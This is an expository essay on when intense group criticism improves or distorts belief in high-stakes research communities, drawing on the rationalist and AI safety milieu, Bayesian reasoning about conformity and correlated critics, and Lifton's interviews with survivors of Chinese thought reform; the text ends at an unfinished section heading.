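# Intense group criticism in high-stakes research communities: when it improves reasoning and when it distorts belief

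## Group feedback practices and the communities that use them

An intense group feedback practice is a planned session in which several people criticise one member of their group, face to face, for that member's conduct, character, plans or thinking. Very different groups have used it. Communist parties practised self-criticism, in which members had to admit their faults before colleagues, who then judged the admission. In the 1960s and 1970s, many Americans joined encounter groups, small groups that sought personal change through frank emotional exchange. Residents of Synanon, a drug-rehabilitation community in California, attacked one another verbally in sessions called the Game. More recently, people who study human reasoning and the dangers of artificial intelligence have tried milder versions. One is the doom circle, a workshop exercise in which the others tell each person why their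 efforts may fail, and that person may answer only "thank you".

Intense group criticism differs from other criticism in four ways. First, several people criticize the target, who cannot easily attribute their judgments to one colleague's bad mood. Second, the group criticizes one person at a time. Third, the critics speak face to face, often in front of people the target depends on for friendship, housing or work. Fourth, they may criticize the person as well as the work. A critic may say that an experiment lacks a control group, and also that the researcher avoids experiments that could prove her wrong.

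Academic peer review also gives one author several critics, but referees usually write separately, often anonymously, and about a manuscript. The author reads their reports alone, can answer point by point, and can take the paper to another journal. A manager's advice may well touch on character and is usually given face to face, but it comes in private from one person whose role the employee knows. Some related practices fit the definition only in part. In debugging, one person helps another find and change beliefs or habits that seem to hold them back, so there is normally a single critic. In circling, members of a group say what they feel and notice about one another in the moment, which may or may not turn into criticism.

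### The rationalist and AI safety communities

The simplest account of AI safety is that the field seeks to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, set out that account and argue that it fits poorly with how some of the field's own researchers and organisations talk. One part of the field worries most that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. As Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes, researchers with that worry built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, which let them avoid academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how their ideas spread through career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Someone who posts on a forum and lives on grants doesn't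 have to face the outside referees that a university researcher must face to have a career.

The rationalist community overlaps heavily with the AI safety community. It formed around the Sequences, a series of blog posts by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think more rationally, and LessWrong, the forum that grew out of them. In an August 2025 article, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, the writer Ozy Brennan calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional" but counts perhaps half a dozen small groups within it that came to hold very strange beliefs. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people connected with such groups, some of them friends or former partners. Brennan therefore had unusual access, but the interviews can't show whether such groups are more common among rationalists than in other subcultures. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are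 no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways.

Both communities contain high-stakes research communities, meaning research groups whose members believe that very large harms or benefits depend on their work. Three organisations matter most for the history of group criticism in these communities.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 under another name to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people. Within three years Yudkowsky, one of its founders, had come to see that making such a system share human values was a problem, and the institute turned to research on it, which the field now calls alignment. MIRI writes in its own history that these efforts failed, and it now argues that the world should stop AI development altogether until someone solves the problem.

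Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 to develop and teach techniques for better thinking. According to its *About* page, CFAR ran about 60 workshops of four and a half days each up to early 2020 and resumed them in 2025. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for autumn 2026. Salamon, writing for CFAR in December 2025, recalls that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way.

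Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011. According to the journalist Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, he sought funding on the thesis that the world's most entrenched problems persist more for lack of insight into human behaviour than for lack of money, ambition or technology. Leverage's researchers chose their own projects, and almost all spent hours examining their own minds with techniques Anders had developed. The group had almost 45 people at its peak, according to LessWrong's *Leverage Research* page. Anders broke up the original organisation in 2019, and a much smaller institute kept the name and turned to studying how sciences begin.

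People moved between these circles. Writing on Leverage's behalf in *Updates from Leverage Research*, Hesketh-Rowe (2021) notes that Leverage supplied volunteer instructors for CFAR's workshops for more than a year. Hesketh-Rowe also recalls a "world saving" mood, shared houses and much argument about what to work on. In such a setting, a critic may also be a housemate, a colleague and a friend of the person who decides on the next grant.

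### Why high stakes make harsh criticism attractive

When research takes years to show results, colleagues' opinions are the quickest feedback available. A firm that sells a bad product usually finds out soon, but a researcher who tries to prevent a catastrophe may wait years for any sign that the work helps. If the catastrophe never comes, she may not learn whether her work had anything to do with it. MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, and it was 2020 before its leaders became pessimistic that its existing research directions would produce results in time.

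But the critics are waiting for the same results. Brennan thinks such results matter a great deal. In the interviews, rationalist groups tended to stay healthy when their members learned to program, wrote for publication or built things, and tended to go wrong when members spent many hours discussing human psychology and one another. Brennan argues that without an external goal that people either achieve or miss, beliefs can drift any distance from reality. This is plausible, but it is based on a handful of groups, many of which Brennan chose because something had already gone wrong in them. Being in trouble may also lead groups to talk about themselves more.

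Self-deception looks especially harmful to people who think the future depends on their judgment. CFAR's *Mission* page lists, among ordinary human failings, "giant blindspots around ego and identity and social pressure". Other people can sometimes see blind spots that we can't see in ourselves, so an hour of discomfort may seem worth it. Brennan describes where this reasoning can lead: someone who believes that their trauma or procrastination keeps them from preventing human extinction would "do anything to fix it". Salamon remembers being frightened about AI risk all the time in CFAR's earlier years. She now faults herself and other staff for trying to do something "to" their guests, and for encouraging the guests to want it.

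The same conviction can also help a person. Mike Blume arrived at an early rationalist group house depressed, lonely and unemployed. He told Brennan that he would get out of bed and learn to program because he believed the future of the universe depended on it. He found work as a programmer and now donates to AI safety and global health.

Politeness also keeps friends and colleagues quiet, often even when they see that a plan will fail, since speaking up would lose them goodwill and gain them nothing. Salamon has a related complaint that in everyday conversation people explain why a reasonable person might act as they do, without sharing the real causes of their choices, which they often do not know. A planned session makes candour easier because the target has agreed to listen, everyone present must contribute, and no single critic has to bear the awkwardness alone.

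High stakes can also make a group worse at hearing criticism, at least from outside. A community can be very hard on its own members and still shield its main assumptions from everyone else. Salamon admits she used to present CFAR as an organisation run in the best or most rational way. Whenever someone argued in public for doing things differently, she felt she had to change course, refute the argument, or keep such people from saying such things again, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked.

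### Agreement, belief and accuracy

In a hypothetical feedback session, a researcher's colleagues tell her one after another that her project is worthless, and at the end she says that they are right.

She may have said it to get out of the room. This is compliance, which means saying one agrees without believing it. The next morning she returns to the project, or still believes in it while working on something her colleagues prefer. Or she may have come to believe what they told her, which is private acceptance. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, explain that psychologists trace compliance mainly to normative influence and acceptance mainly to informational influence. Normative influence works through the wish to be accepted by a group, or at least to avoid open conflict with it. Informational influence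 works when people look to others for evidence about the world, and it should be strongest when the matter is ambiguous or the person is unsure. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* distinguishes more simply between a desire to be liked and a desire to be right.

In "informational influence," a researcher who wants to be right treats her colleagues' opinion as evidence. How good that evidence is depends on what they know about her project, so she may sincerely accept a false judgment. Accuracy is therefore a third outcome, separate from what she says and what she believes, and one can assess it only by examining the project.

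Valid criticism of uncertain work can leave a researcher's beliefs less accurate if she overcorrects. Suppose she enters the session thinking that her project has a 70 per cent chance of producing something useful, while a fair reading of the evidence supports 40 per cent. Her colleagues are right that she is overconfident, by 30 percentage points. If she leaves believing 5 per cent, she has moved in the right direction, but her estimate is now 35 points too low, which is slightly less accurate than before.

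These cases can look identical to someone in the room. Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, make the general point that very different motives can lead to the same observed behaviour, so a public statement alone is a poor guide to what a person believes. They build on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who distinguished compliance from internalisation, in which a person adopts a view because it fits their own values. Kelman also described identification, in which a person adopts a view because they value their tie to the people who hold it. Identification matters in a close community because the researcher might sincerely believe that her project is worthless while she belongs to the group, then find the belief fading some months after she leaves.

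The researcher's answer at the end of a session is therefore not enough to show what the session achieved. Her private belief might show up in an anonymous questionnaire a few weeks later, or in what she does when nobody is watching. The project's value becomes clear, if ever, when someone finishes it or tests its main assumption. Her answer can also mislead in either direction. She might defend the project stubbornly in front of everyone and drop it a week later, for good reasons she first heard in the session. If she merely complied, her colleagues may count her as one more person who agrees and become more confident without any new evidence.

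### False belief and psychological injury

Epistemic harm is damage to what people believe: they end up with false beliefs, or with more confidence than the evidence supports. Psychological injury is damage to the person, such as lasting panic, depression or loss of trust. Either can occur without the other, though people who argue about harsh feedback often treat them as the same thing. A researcher may leave a feedback session cheerful but wrongly convinced that she should abandon a sound project. She is unhurt, but the people who would have used her work lose out. If her colleagues' criticism is right, she may be right to accept it and still have panic attacks for months because of how they delivered it.

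Brennan describes cases in which false beliefs did little harm. Some of the strange rationalist groups seem to have produced nothing worse than bad opinions. Many effective altruists, members of a closely linked movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, defer too readily to more experienced members, but Brennan thinks this leads only to poorly thought-out views about charities. In other cases, the belief itself does serious harm. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, taught that people act from hidden selfish motives and constantly deceive themselves and others. One interviewee ranked this teaching as the group's worst harm, above sexual boundary violations and coerced drug-taking, because it took so long to recover the ability to trust other people.

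The distinction affects what counts as a good result. On its *About* page, CFAR reports that participants in its earlier workshops gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they came, and that their life satisfaction had risen by 0.17 standard deviations a year later. These figures cover whole workshops, of which group criticism was at most a small part. They are some evidence that most people enjoyed the experience and came to no harm, although an average can hide a few who did badly. Such questions cannot measure whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. The same distinction applies to safeguards, since a kinder tone and an easy exit may protect people from injury without correcting mistaken critics.

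The question is when intense group criticism makes a research group's beliefs more accurate, and when it produces injury or agreement without accuracy. The evidence begins with reasoning about what criticism can reveal. Interviews and archives cover Soviet science and thought reform, the Chinese Communist programme of the late 1940s and 1950s that used confession, study and group criticism to change people's beliefs. Outcome studies cover encounter groups, trials have tested confrontational treatment, and controlled experiments have examined conformity and dissent. Field studies of work teams examine psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and disagree without punishment. Former participants and staff have written first-hand accounts of CFAR and Leverage.

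## When criticism carries information and when it does not

A colleague's remark is evidence about a project only if she would probably have said something else if the project had been different. The same is true of a researcher's reply to her critics and of the critics' silence. Simple probability can make this precise, and it points to five conditions under which a group learns much less from a feedback session than its members think. The figures for research groups in this section are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

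### Agreement under pressure

Suppose colleagues tell a researcher that her project rests on a mistaken assumption. A well-informed outsider gives this criticism a 30 per cent chance of being true. The researcher then accepts it, and the outsider has to decide how much her acceptance is worth. That depends on how often people in her position accept true criticisms and how often they accept false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two rates (the vertical bar means "given"):

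P(true | accepts) = P(accepts | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(accepts | true) × P(true) + P(accepts | false) × P(false)]

Suppose an outsider thinks a criticism of a group member has a 30 per cent chance of being true, then sees her accept it. If people accept 80 per cent of true criticisms and 10 per cent of false ones, the outsider's estimate rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77 per cent. But if the group presses her until she answers, and people under such pressure accept 95 per cent of true criticisms and 70 per cent of false ones, the estimate rises only to 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.49), or about 37 per cent.

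People accept more true criticisms under pressure, so a group that remembers only those cases will think that pressure works. But people also accept more false ones. Acceptance is evidence that a criticism is true only to the extent that people accept true criticisms at a higher rate than false ones, and the ratio of those rates has fallen from 8 to about 1.4. When the rates are equal, as they nearly are in a forced confession, accepting a criticism is no evidence that it is true.

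A researcher's refusal to accept a criticism is still informative under pressure. In the pressured session, people reject 5 per cent of true criticisms and 30 per cent of false ones, so a refusal lowers the estimated probability that the criticism is true from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. The group therefore learns more from a refusal than from an acceptance, which is more common.

The calculation needs two rates that no one in the group knows. The group could estimate them only by checking, months later, which of the criticisms its members accepted had turned out to be right. The calculation also uses the researcher's answer as the only evidence. If a critic has found an error in her code, anyone can check the code without relying on her answer.

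### Silence

Three colleagues read a plan that has a 30 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and none of them objects. If each would report such a flaw with probability 0.6, all three would stay silent about a flawed plan 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so their silence lowers the chance of a flaw to about 3 per cent. If fear reduces each colleague's probability of speaking to 0.1, all three would stay silent about a flawed plan 73 per cent of the time, and the chance of a flaw falls only to about 24 per cent. The planner hears no objections in either case, and her colleagues may know just as much about the plan in the second case as in the first.

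This model assumes that the three readers decide separately. If they always notice and report the same things, they count as one reader, and even with the higher reporting rate, there is still a 15 per cent chance of a flaw when none of them reports one.

The model also assumes that nobody reports a flaw that isn't there. This is a poor assumption for a session where everyone has to criticise, because compulsory criticism can be nearly as uninformative as compulsory praise. If each critic alleges a serious flaw 60 per cent of the time when the plan has one and 50 per cent of the time when it has none, three allegations raise the probability that the plan has one only from 30 to about 43 per cent. If critics alleged a flaw in only 10 per cent of cases where there was none, the probability would rise to about 99 per cent.

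### Critics who copy one another

Eight people making the same complaint sound like eight pieces of evidence. How many they are worth depends on r, the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they go wrong independently and one if they always go wrong together. For n critics, the effective number of independent critics is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

With eight critics and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8. The eighth critic adds less than 0.03. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to panels of AI judges, shows that the result can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of critics can provide more information than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that, for estimates with normally distributed errors, a set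 of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller set of independent ones.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates two kinds of error that a panel can make. Noise is accidental variation from one judgment to the next, and averaging reduces it. Bias is the error a judge makes consistently, and averaging reduces only the part that the other judges do not share. Averaging twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, while noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel becomes steadier and more confident but stays almost as biased as any one member. Researchers who learned the field from the same few writers and discussed the project with each other could easily be such a panel.

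When critics tend to make the same errors, their agreement carries less information than agreement among the same number of independent critics. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged 1,000 items but provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong on about one question in twenty million, but with a correlation of 0.5 this happened on about one in 66. Both results come from software, and the correlation among human colleagues could be higher or lower.

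Human critics can also come to share an error for reasons unrelated to the person they criticize. In *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting* (1631), the German Jesuit Friedrich Spee rejected the argument that accused witches must be telling the truth when several of them named the same woman. Prisoners under torture, he wrote, named whoever already had a bad reputation, court officials let slip who had been denounced, and some interrogators suggested names themselves. *Extremism and Social Learning* describes people as "Credulous Bayesians", who give too much weight to what others say when the speakers draw on common sources, as these prisoners did.

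The formula assumes that every pair of critics is equally correlated, so it fits one close group better than two rival groups. r measures shared error, and agreement alone doesn't show that critics share errors. Eight people who have never met will all object to a bridge design with a missing support because the objection is correct.

### Diagnoses that no reply can answer

Spee also described accusations of witchcraft that any evidence would confirm. A bad life counted as evidence against the accused woman, but so did a good one, because witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Fear on arrest was taken as a sign of a guilty conscience, and calm as typical of witches. If she refuted the charges, her eloquence was taken as proof that she was a witch.

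A research group can, without any malice, criticize someone in a way that treats any reply as confirmation. For example, a colleague might tell a researcher that she avoids decisive experiments because she is afraid of being wrong. If she agrees, the colleague takes the criticism as confirmed, and if she disagrees, the colleague takes her reply as defensiveness, which the same fear would produce.

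A researcher's denial that she is fearful could be evidence that she is, but then her agreement must be evidence that she is not. Suppose that 60 per cent of fearful researchers would deny the charge, compared with 50 per cent of others, and that a critic is initially 30 per cent confident that she is fearful. A denial should raise that confidence to about 34 per cent, and agreement should lower it to about 26 per cent. Weighted by the probability of each reply, the unrounded figures average 30 per cent, as Bayes' rule requires. A critic who becomes more confident whichever way she answers is reasoning incorrectly.

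Psychoanalysts have long been accused of working on the principle of "Heads I win, tails you lose", and Freud (1937) answered one such critic in *Constructions in Analysis*. He replied that he took neither a patient's "Yes" nor a "No" at face value. A "No" was no evidence that the analyst was right, and a "Yes" had no value unless the patient went on to produce new memories that fitted. Only the later course of the analysis could show whether the analyst was right. A critic in a feedback session could well adopt this standard. It is a good answer but an incomplete one, because the analyst still judged what fitted. Freud counted the remark "I should never have thought that" as reliable confirmation, and in some patients he also counted a worsening of symptoms.

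The philosopher Karl Popper thought such reasoning made Freud's theory impossible to refute and therefore pseudoscientific. *Science versus Pseudoscience* (2015) notes that few scientists accept falsifiability as a necessary test of science, or as a sufficient one, since astrology makes claims that researchers have tested and found false. In a feedback session, a diagnosis that the researcher can't answer may still be true, and there may be evidence about it elsewhere. Her colleagues could list the experiments she might have run last year and see whether she passed over the risky ones, provided they say beforehand what pattern of choices would change their minds.

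### Members who leave

Suppose ten members of a group of 20 support the strategy and ten doubt it, and six of the doubters leave after a harsh session. Support rises from 50 per cent to 71 per cent (ten of 14), though nobody has changed their mind. The group also becomes worse at checking itself. The chance that three members picked at random to review a plan will include at least one doubter falls from 89 per cent to 67 per cent.

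Yudkowsky compared this process to the way physicists cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* offers it as an alternative to cognitive dissonance, the usual explanation of why some sects become more fervent after a prophecy fails. In the usual explanation, believers who have given up a great deal cannot bear to have been wrong, so they believe more strongly. Yudkowsky suggested that the sect may instead become more fervent because its moderates leave. One of the essay's examples is a mailing list where a few members insulted every libertarian. Most libertarians left, most of those who stayed stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. These examples are anecdotes, and determining how much of a shift came from departures and how much from changed minds would require following individual members over time.

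Exit can also distort how the remaining members judge an argument. Suppose a case has five steps, and at each step 80 per cent of people accept it and the rest leave. Of 100 people who start, about 33 accept the whole case. *But have they engaged with the arguments* points out that these believers will feel secure, because nearly everyone they know who has studied the whole case accepts it, and each sceptic left over a step that most people find convincing.

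The same worry came up in the effective altruism movement in December 2022, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. *EA is probably undergoing “Evaporative Cooling” right now* warned that the people who stayed might be less able to see weaknesses in the movement's beliefs, but it gave no count of the people who had left.

This arithmetic does not show who was right. The six who left may have misunderstood the strategy. A group that reargues its basic assumptions for every newcomer also gets little done, as Yudkowsky concedes in his essay, citing the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only once its practitioners can take a body of technical knowledge for granted.

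### What intense criticism can bring out

The best argument for intense criticism is that it can get silent colleagues to speak. If politeness leaves each of three colleagues with a 10 per cent chance of reporting a serious flaw, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will report it. If a planned session raises each colleague's chance to 60 per cent, the chance that at least one will report it rises to 94 per cent. For a group whose mistakes could be disastrous, that increase would justify a good deal of discomfort.

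In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains why doubts can remain hidden even when almost everyone has them. He uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where people publicly express a different preference from the one they would express in a secret ballot. In his model, each person considers both the rewards and punishments for taking a public position and the discomfort of betraying their own view. The rewards of taking a side grow with the number of people already on it. A government that most people hate can therefore look secure until some small event makes the opposition seem a little larger. Then a few people switch, which makes it safer for others to do so. For example, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled.

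Suppose that all ten members of a research group privately think the main project will fail. Two of them would say so if one other person did, a third would need two others, and so on up to the last, who would need nine. Nobody speaks, because each is waiting for someone else. If the rules of a session require one of the first two to give an honest opinion, the other follows, then the third, and soon all ten have spoken. Each member already expected the project to fail, but now learns that the others do too.

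But the model also gives a reason to distrust a sudden surge of criticism. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters in Iran joined the opposition as it gained strength, and those who had liked him best held out longest. Once criticism becomes the safe position, members who think the project is sound may join in too, so a group that admires harshness can produce insincere criticism as readily as a polite group produces insincere praise.

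Kuran's account applies only partly to research groups. It treats private preferences as fixed, though a feedback session may change them. It assumes that each person has too little influence to affect the outcome, which is reasonable for a citizen of Iran but less so for one of ten researchers. It also concerns what people want, while a research group mostly needs to know what its members believe. Kuran's test of a private preference is the secret ballot, which suggests that a group might learn about hidden doubts from an anonymous questionnaire, without making anyone hear them face to face.

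### Longino's conditions

The philosopher of science Helen Longino asks a similar question about whole scientific communities in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996). She starts from the premise that data alone never determine which theory they support, because scientists connect the two through background assumptions. One researcher may see a failed pilot study as evidence against a method, and another as evidence that the pilot was badly run. An assumption that everyone shares is hard to notice, so Longino argues that critics with different points of view are needed to expose it. She sets four conditions for such criticism to turn individual opinion into knowledge.

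- **Venues.** The community needs publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- **Uptake.** Tolerating dissent isn't enough. The community's beliefs have to change over time in response to it.
- **Shared standards.** Critics appeal to public standards that make their objections relevant to the community's aims, and people outside the community can apply those standards too. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
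- **Tempered equality of authority.** Consensus must come from critical discussion in which all relevant perspectives have a place. It must not come from political or economic power, or from excluding dissenters. Longino does not ask that everyone have equal authority on every subject, whatever their training or record.

A feedback session provides a venue for criticism but may fail Longino's other conditions. If the critics control the researcher's salary, she may agree because of their economic power. A diagnosis that only insiders know how to make doesn't rest on a public standard, and a group that drives out its doubters excludes perspectives it needs. Uptake is the easiest condition to misread. It requires the community's beliefs to change, including those of the critics, so a researcher giving way to her colleagues is not enough. If the same people always give way to the same critics,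 there has been little uptake, even if they apologise often.

These conditions describe a community over years, so an hour-long session that breaks one of them may do no harm if members can reply in writing the following week. They also set no numerical thresholds, and a group could satisfy them reasonably well and still be wrong. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects more fundamentally that objectivity in Longino's sense amounts to agreement between people about standards that depend on their context. On that reading, a diverse community gives its members a fairer hearing, but Longino has not shown that it brings them closer to the truth.

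## Interviews with people who went through Chinese thought reform

A group that presses its members until they agree learns little from their agreement, but the pressure may still change what they believe. Chinese thought reform applied far more pressure than a feedback session does. Two research teams interviewed some people who had been through it, once they were out of China and could speak freely.

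The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton spent 17 months on interviews in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) reports on 25 Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons, about half of them missionaries, and 15 Chinese refugees, most of whom had gone through reform at universities or special colleges. Lifton usually met the Westerners within days of their release, talked with each for 15 to 20 hours, and visited many of them again three or four years later. The Chinese interviews are weaker evidence because most of the refugees were describing events from one to four years earlier, and 11 of the 15 spoke through an interpreter. All 15 had also chosen to leave China, so Lifton counted them as failures of thought reform, and his sample left out the people it had won over, who were still in China.

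The psychologist Edgar Schein first studied American soldiers returning from Chinese prison camps in Korea in 1953. For *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) interviewed 15 American civilians three to five years after their imprisonment by the Chinese. They looked for people who had either changed a great deal or resisted successfully, so the share of converts in their sample can't show how common conversion was.

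### The study group in a prison cell

Guards put a French doctor, whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent, in a bare eight-by-twelve-foot cell with eight Chinese prisoners. The prisoners were well advanced in their own reform and could earn credit towards release by reforming him. They sat him in the middle, called him a spy and told him to confess. When he said that he was only a doctor, they answered that the government never made a mistake. A judge questioned him at night and his cellmates took over by day, keeping him awake for eight days and nights. He wore chains on his ankles and handcuffs behind his back, and had to eat from the bowl using only his mouth. He soon confessed to belonging to an American spy ring that he had made up.

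After about two months, officials took off Vincent's chains, let him sleep eight hours a night and told him that they only wanted to help. Three weeks later he joined the cell's study group, which met for ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist newspaper, book or pamphlet, and then each man had to give his opinion and criticise the opinions of the others. The discussion soon moved from politics to the prisoners themselves. Each man had to find his own "wrong thoughts", trace them to his class or country, and denounce them. The group accused Vincent of draining the blood of the people if he drank a lot of water, and of imperialist expansion if he took up too much room in his sleep. If a man had nothing to denounce for a week, the group treated him as resisting.

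Vincent once asked why China had not confiscated all capitalist property, as the Soviet Union had. His cellmates gave him reasons until he said he was convinced. He had the right to call an inspector if their reasons didn't satisfy him, but he told Lifton he would never have used it, because another round of denunciation might follow. So although the group had a procedure for disagreement, it had no way to find out whether its arguments were any good. The eight cellmates' views also provided little more information than one person's would have, because the cell chief reported to officials every day and took instructions from them.

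The judge had Vincent rewrite his confession after more than a year, and again in his third year. Each version was shorter and closer to real events. Vincent had once mentioned the price of shoes, and that he couldn't buy petrol for his car, to a man who knew an American military attaché. The confession described this as passing on economic intelligence. As his attitude improved, officials gave him an hour of outdoor exercise a day and let him teach French and medicine. After three and a half years they filmed him with his confession and expelled him.

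### Father Luca

An Italian priest, whom Lifton calls Francis Luca, promised himself before his arrest that he would say nothing false. The judge wanted to know about Luca's dealings with Father C, a priest who had worked against the Communists. On the second night, when Luca couldn't name one of Father C's assistants, the judge had 20-pound weights chained to his ankles. On the third night, in great pain, Luca said he had met Father C in Rome in 1939. This was untrue, but the judge immediately let him stand up.

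For the next month his cellmates kept him on his feet and awake, and he reckoned that he slept about 16 hours in all. He confessed to hiding a radio transmitter, to running a ring of boys who committed sabotage, and to working for a spy organisation under Father C. His cellmates argued him into the confession about the spy organisation. When Luca protested that he had only just come to China at the time and knew no Chinese, they replied that he knew other languages and so could have written letters. They asked him what one calls a man who writes letters for an organisation, and he said, "Secretary." He came to believe that he really had written two or three letters.

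Guards then beat Luca so badly that they fractured several of his vertebrae. Three months later the judge told him that his confession was a muddle and that he should start again with only the truth. Luca tried to withdraw the false parts, but the cell chief refused to accept this, on the grounds that an innocent man would not be in prison. So Luca looked for things he had really done and made them sound worse. He described ordinary remarks to colleagues about the civil war as military intelligence. After a year the beatings stopped, and a new cell chief demanded that he confess bad thoughts as well as bad deeds. Luca invented some of these thoughts too, including warm feelings for President Truman. Near the end of his imprisonment he was helping to get confessions out of new prisoners, including a Chinese Catholic priest.

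When officials expelled him after three and a half years, he told reporters that his arrest had been a misunderstanding. Within days he was telling Lifton that the accusations were false. But he still had one false memory, that a priest he knew had been in the next cell. He had even confessed to coughing to get the priest's attention. Nobody in his own cell could have corrected this memory or had any reason to try, and he gave it up only when people in Hong Kong told him that the priest had never been arrested.

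When Lifton later visited him in Italy, Luca was writing and debating against the Chinese Communists and was more hostile to them than he had been in Hong Kong. He still thought they were right that peasants needed a way to escape the moneylender, an idea he had held in a vaguer form before prison. He was troubled by a letter the judge had made him write to a young Chinese Catholic, denouncing his own religious work. He also felt he spoke more easily in public than before his arrest.

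### The revolutionary colleges

Most thought reform took place outside prisons. Lifton found that force was more prominent in the prison and military programmes, while moral appeal was more prominent in programmes for the rest of the population. The revolutionary colleges ran courses of about six months for intellectuals and made great use of self-criticism, which the Soviet Communist Party also practised. Officials pressed some students to attend, but others applied. Hu Wei-han, a former student leader who had worked with the Communist underground, went to a revolutionary college near Peking after a friend told him that his thoughts were still bourgeois.

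The staff put Hu in a group of ten and left the students alone for about two weeks to get to know one another. They talked freely about their families, disappointments and hopes, and Hu was happy. They then had lectures, one more than five hours long, and group discussion all day. At the end of the first course, each student wrote a "thought summary" on how it had changed his view of society and read it out for the others to criticise. The students now accused one another over things they had confided in the first weeks. Hu, as group leader, had to report on the others at least once a day, and the staff moved enthusiastic students between groups so that Hu's group always had one or two.

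The criticisms made it hard to give an acceptable answer. A student who applied his own viewpoint was accused of "subjectivism", and one who looked at matters with detachment was accused of "objectivism". When Hu felt ill, the school doctor told him his thoughts were sick and he would feel better once he had completed his reform.

For the final summary, each student wrote a life history of 5,000 to 25,000 Chinese characters, beginning two generations back. Everyone in the group had to sign it and shared responsibility if it was too lenient. Some students faced criticism for several days and wrote many revisions. Graduation depended on the result, and students heard rumours that those who failed badly went to labour camps. Hu had also watched the college denounce one student in front of about 3,000 others.

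The college made Hu steadily more hostile to Communism, even as reading Lenin made him better at sounding orthodox. Many younger students took part in reform with what looked like real enthusiasm. Hu guessed that as many as a third of the students had symptoms such as insomnia or stomach trouble. One student killed himself, and two went to mental hospitals. This account comes from one refugee's recollections years later, and Lifton suspected that Hu may have exaggerated at least one scene in which he stood up to the staff.

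### Eight features of totalism

Lifton used his interviews to identify eight features of "ideological totalism", his term for a setting that demands all-or-nothing belief. Six of them affect how well a group can reason.

The most basic of Lifton's themes is milieu control, the control of communication. It covers what people read, whom they talk to, and eventually what they dare to say to themselves. Vincent knew nothing of food rationing in China until he left prison, and at first he refused to believe it. A research group that discourages its members from discussing their work with outsiders has a mild form of the same problem, because errors that everyone inside shares will last longer.

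The demand for purity divides the world into good and evil and requires people to get rid of every trace of evil. Nobody can do this, so people always have something to feel guilty about. This guilt contributes to the cult of confession, in which admitting faults becomes a duty and a sign of loyalty, whether or not the faults exist. Luca's confession of fondness for Truman is an example. Confession can also give a person standing to judge others, as it did for the advanced prisoners in Vincent's cell. If a group wants to know its members' actual mistakes, false confessions are worse than none because they hide the real mistakes.

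Lifton uses the phrase "sacred science" for a doctrine that nobody may question and that also claims to be scientific. A believer can then treat a doubter as both wicked and irrational. Loaded language protects the doctrine by giving people short phrases that cut off argument. People in the colleges used "bourgeois" this way. In a research group, "motivated reasoning" may be a fair description of a colleague's mistake, but it can also cut off argument if people use it instead of answering him. Where doctrine comes before experience, a person whose memories contradict the theory has to reinterpret them. One priest pointed to the Church's help for the sick and the poor, and was told that this made matters worse because it gave the Chinese a good impression of foreigners.

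The other two features have less to do with reasoning. In mystical manipulation, leaders arrange events and feelings to seem spontaneous and part of a higher purpose. In the dispensing of existence, the group decides who has a right to exist.

Lifton drew the list from interviews with 40 people and didn't test whether groups with more of these features hold more false beliefs. He also didn't specify how much of a feature is too much, which matters because most laboratories have some jargon and some assumptions that nobody wants to reopen. In his 1989 preface, Lifton recalled hearing that people used the chapter to talk recruits out of cults, and that cult leaders studied it to distance their groups from the patterns it described.

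### Unfreezing, changing and refreezing

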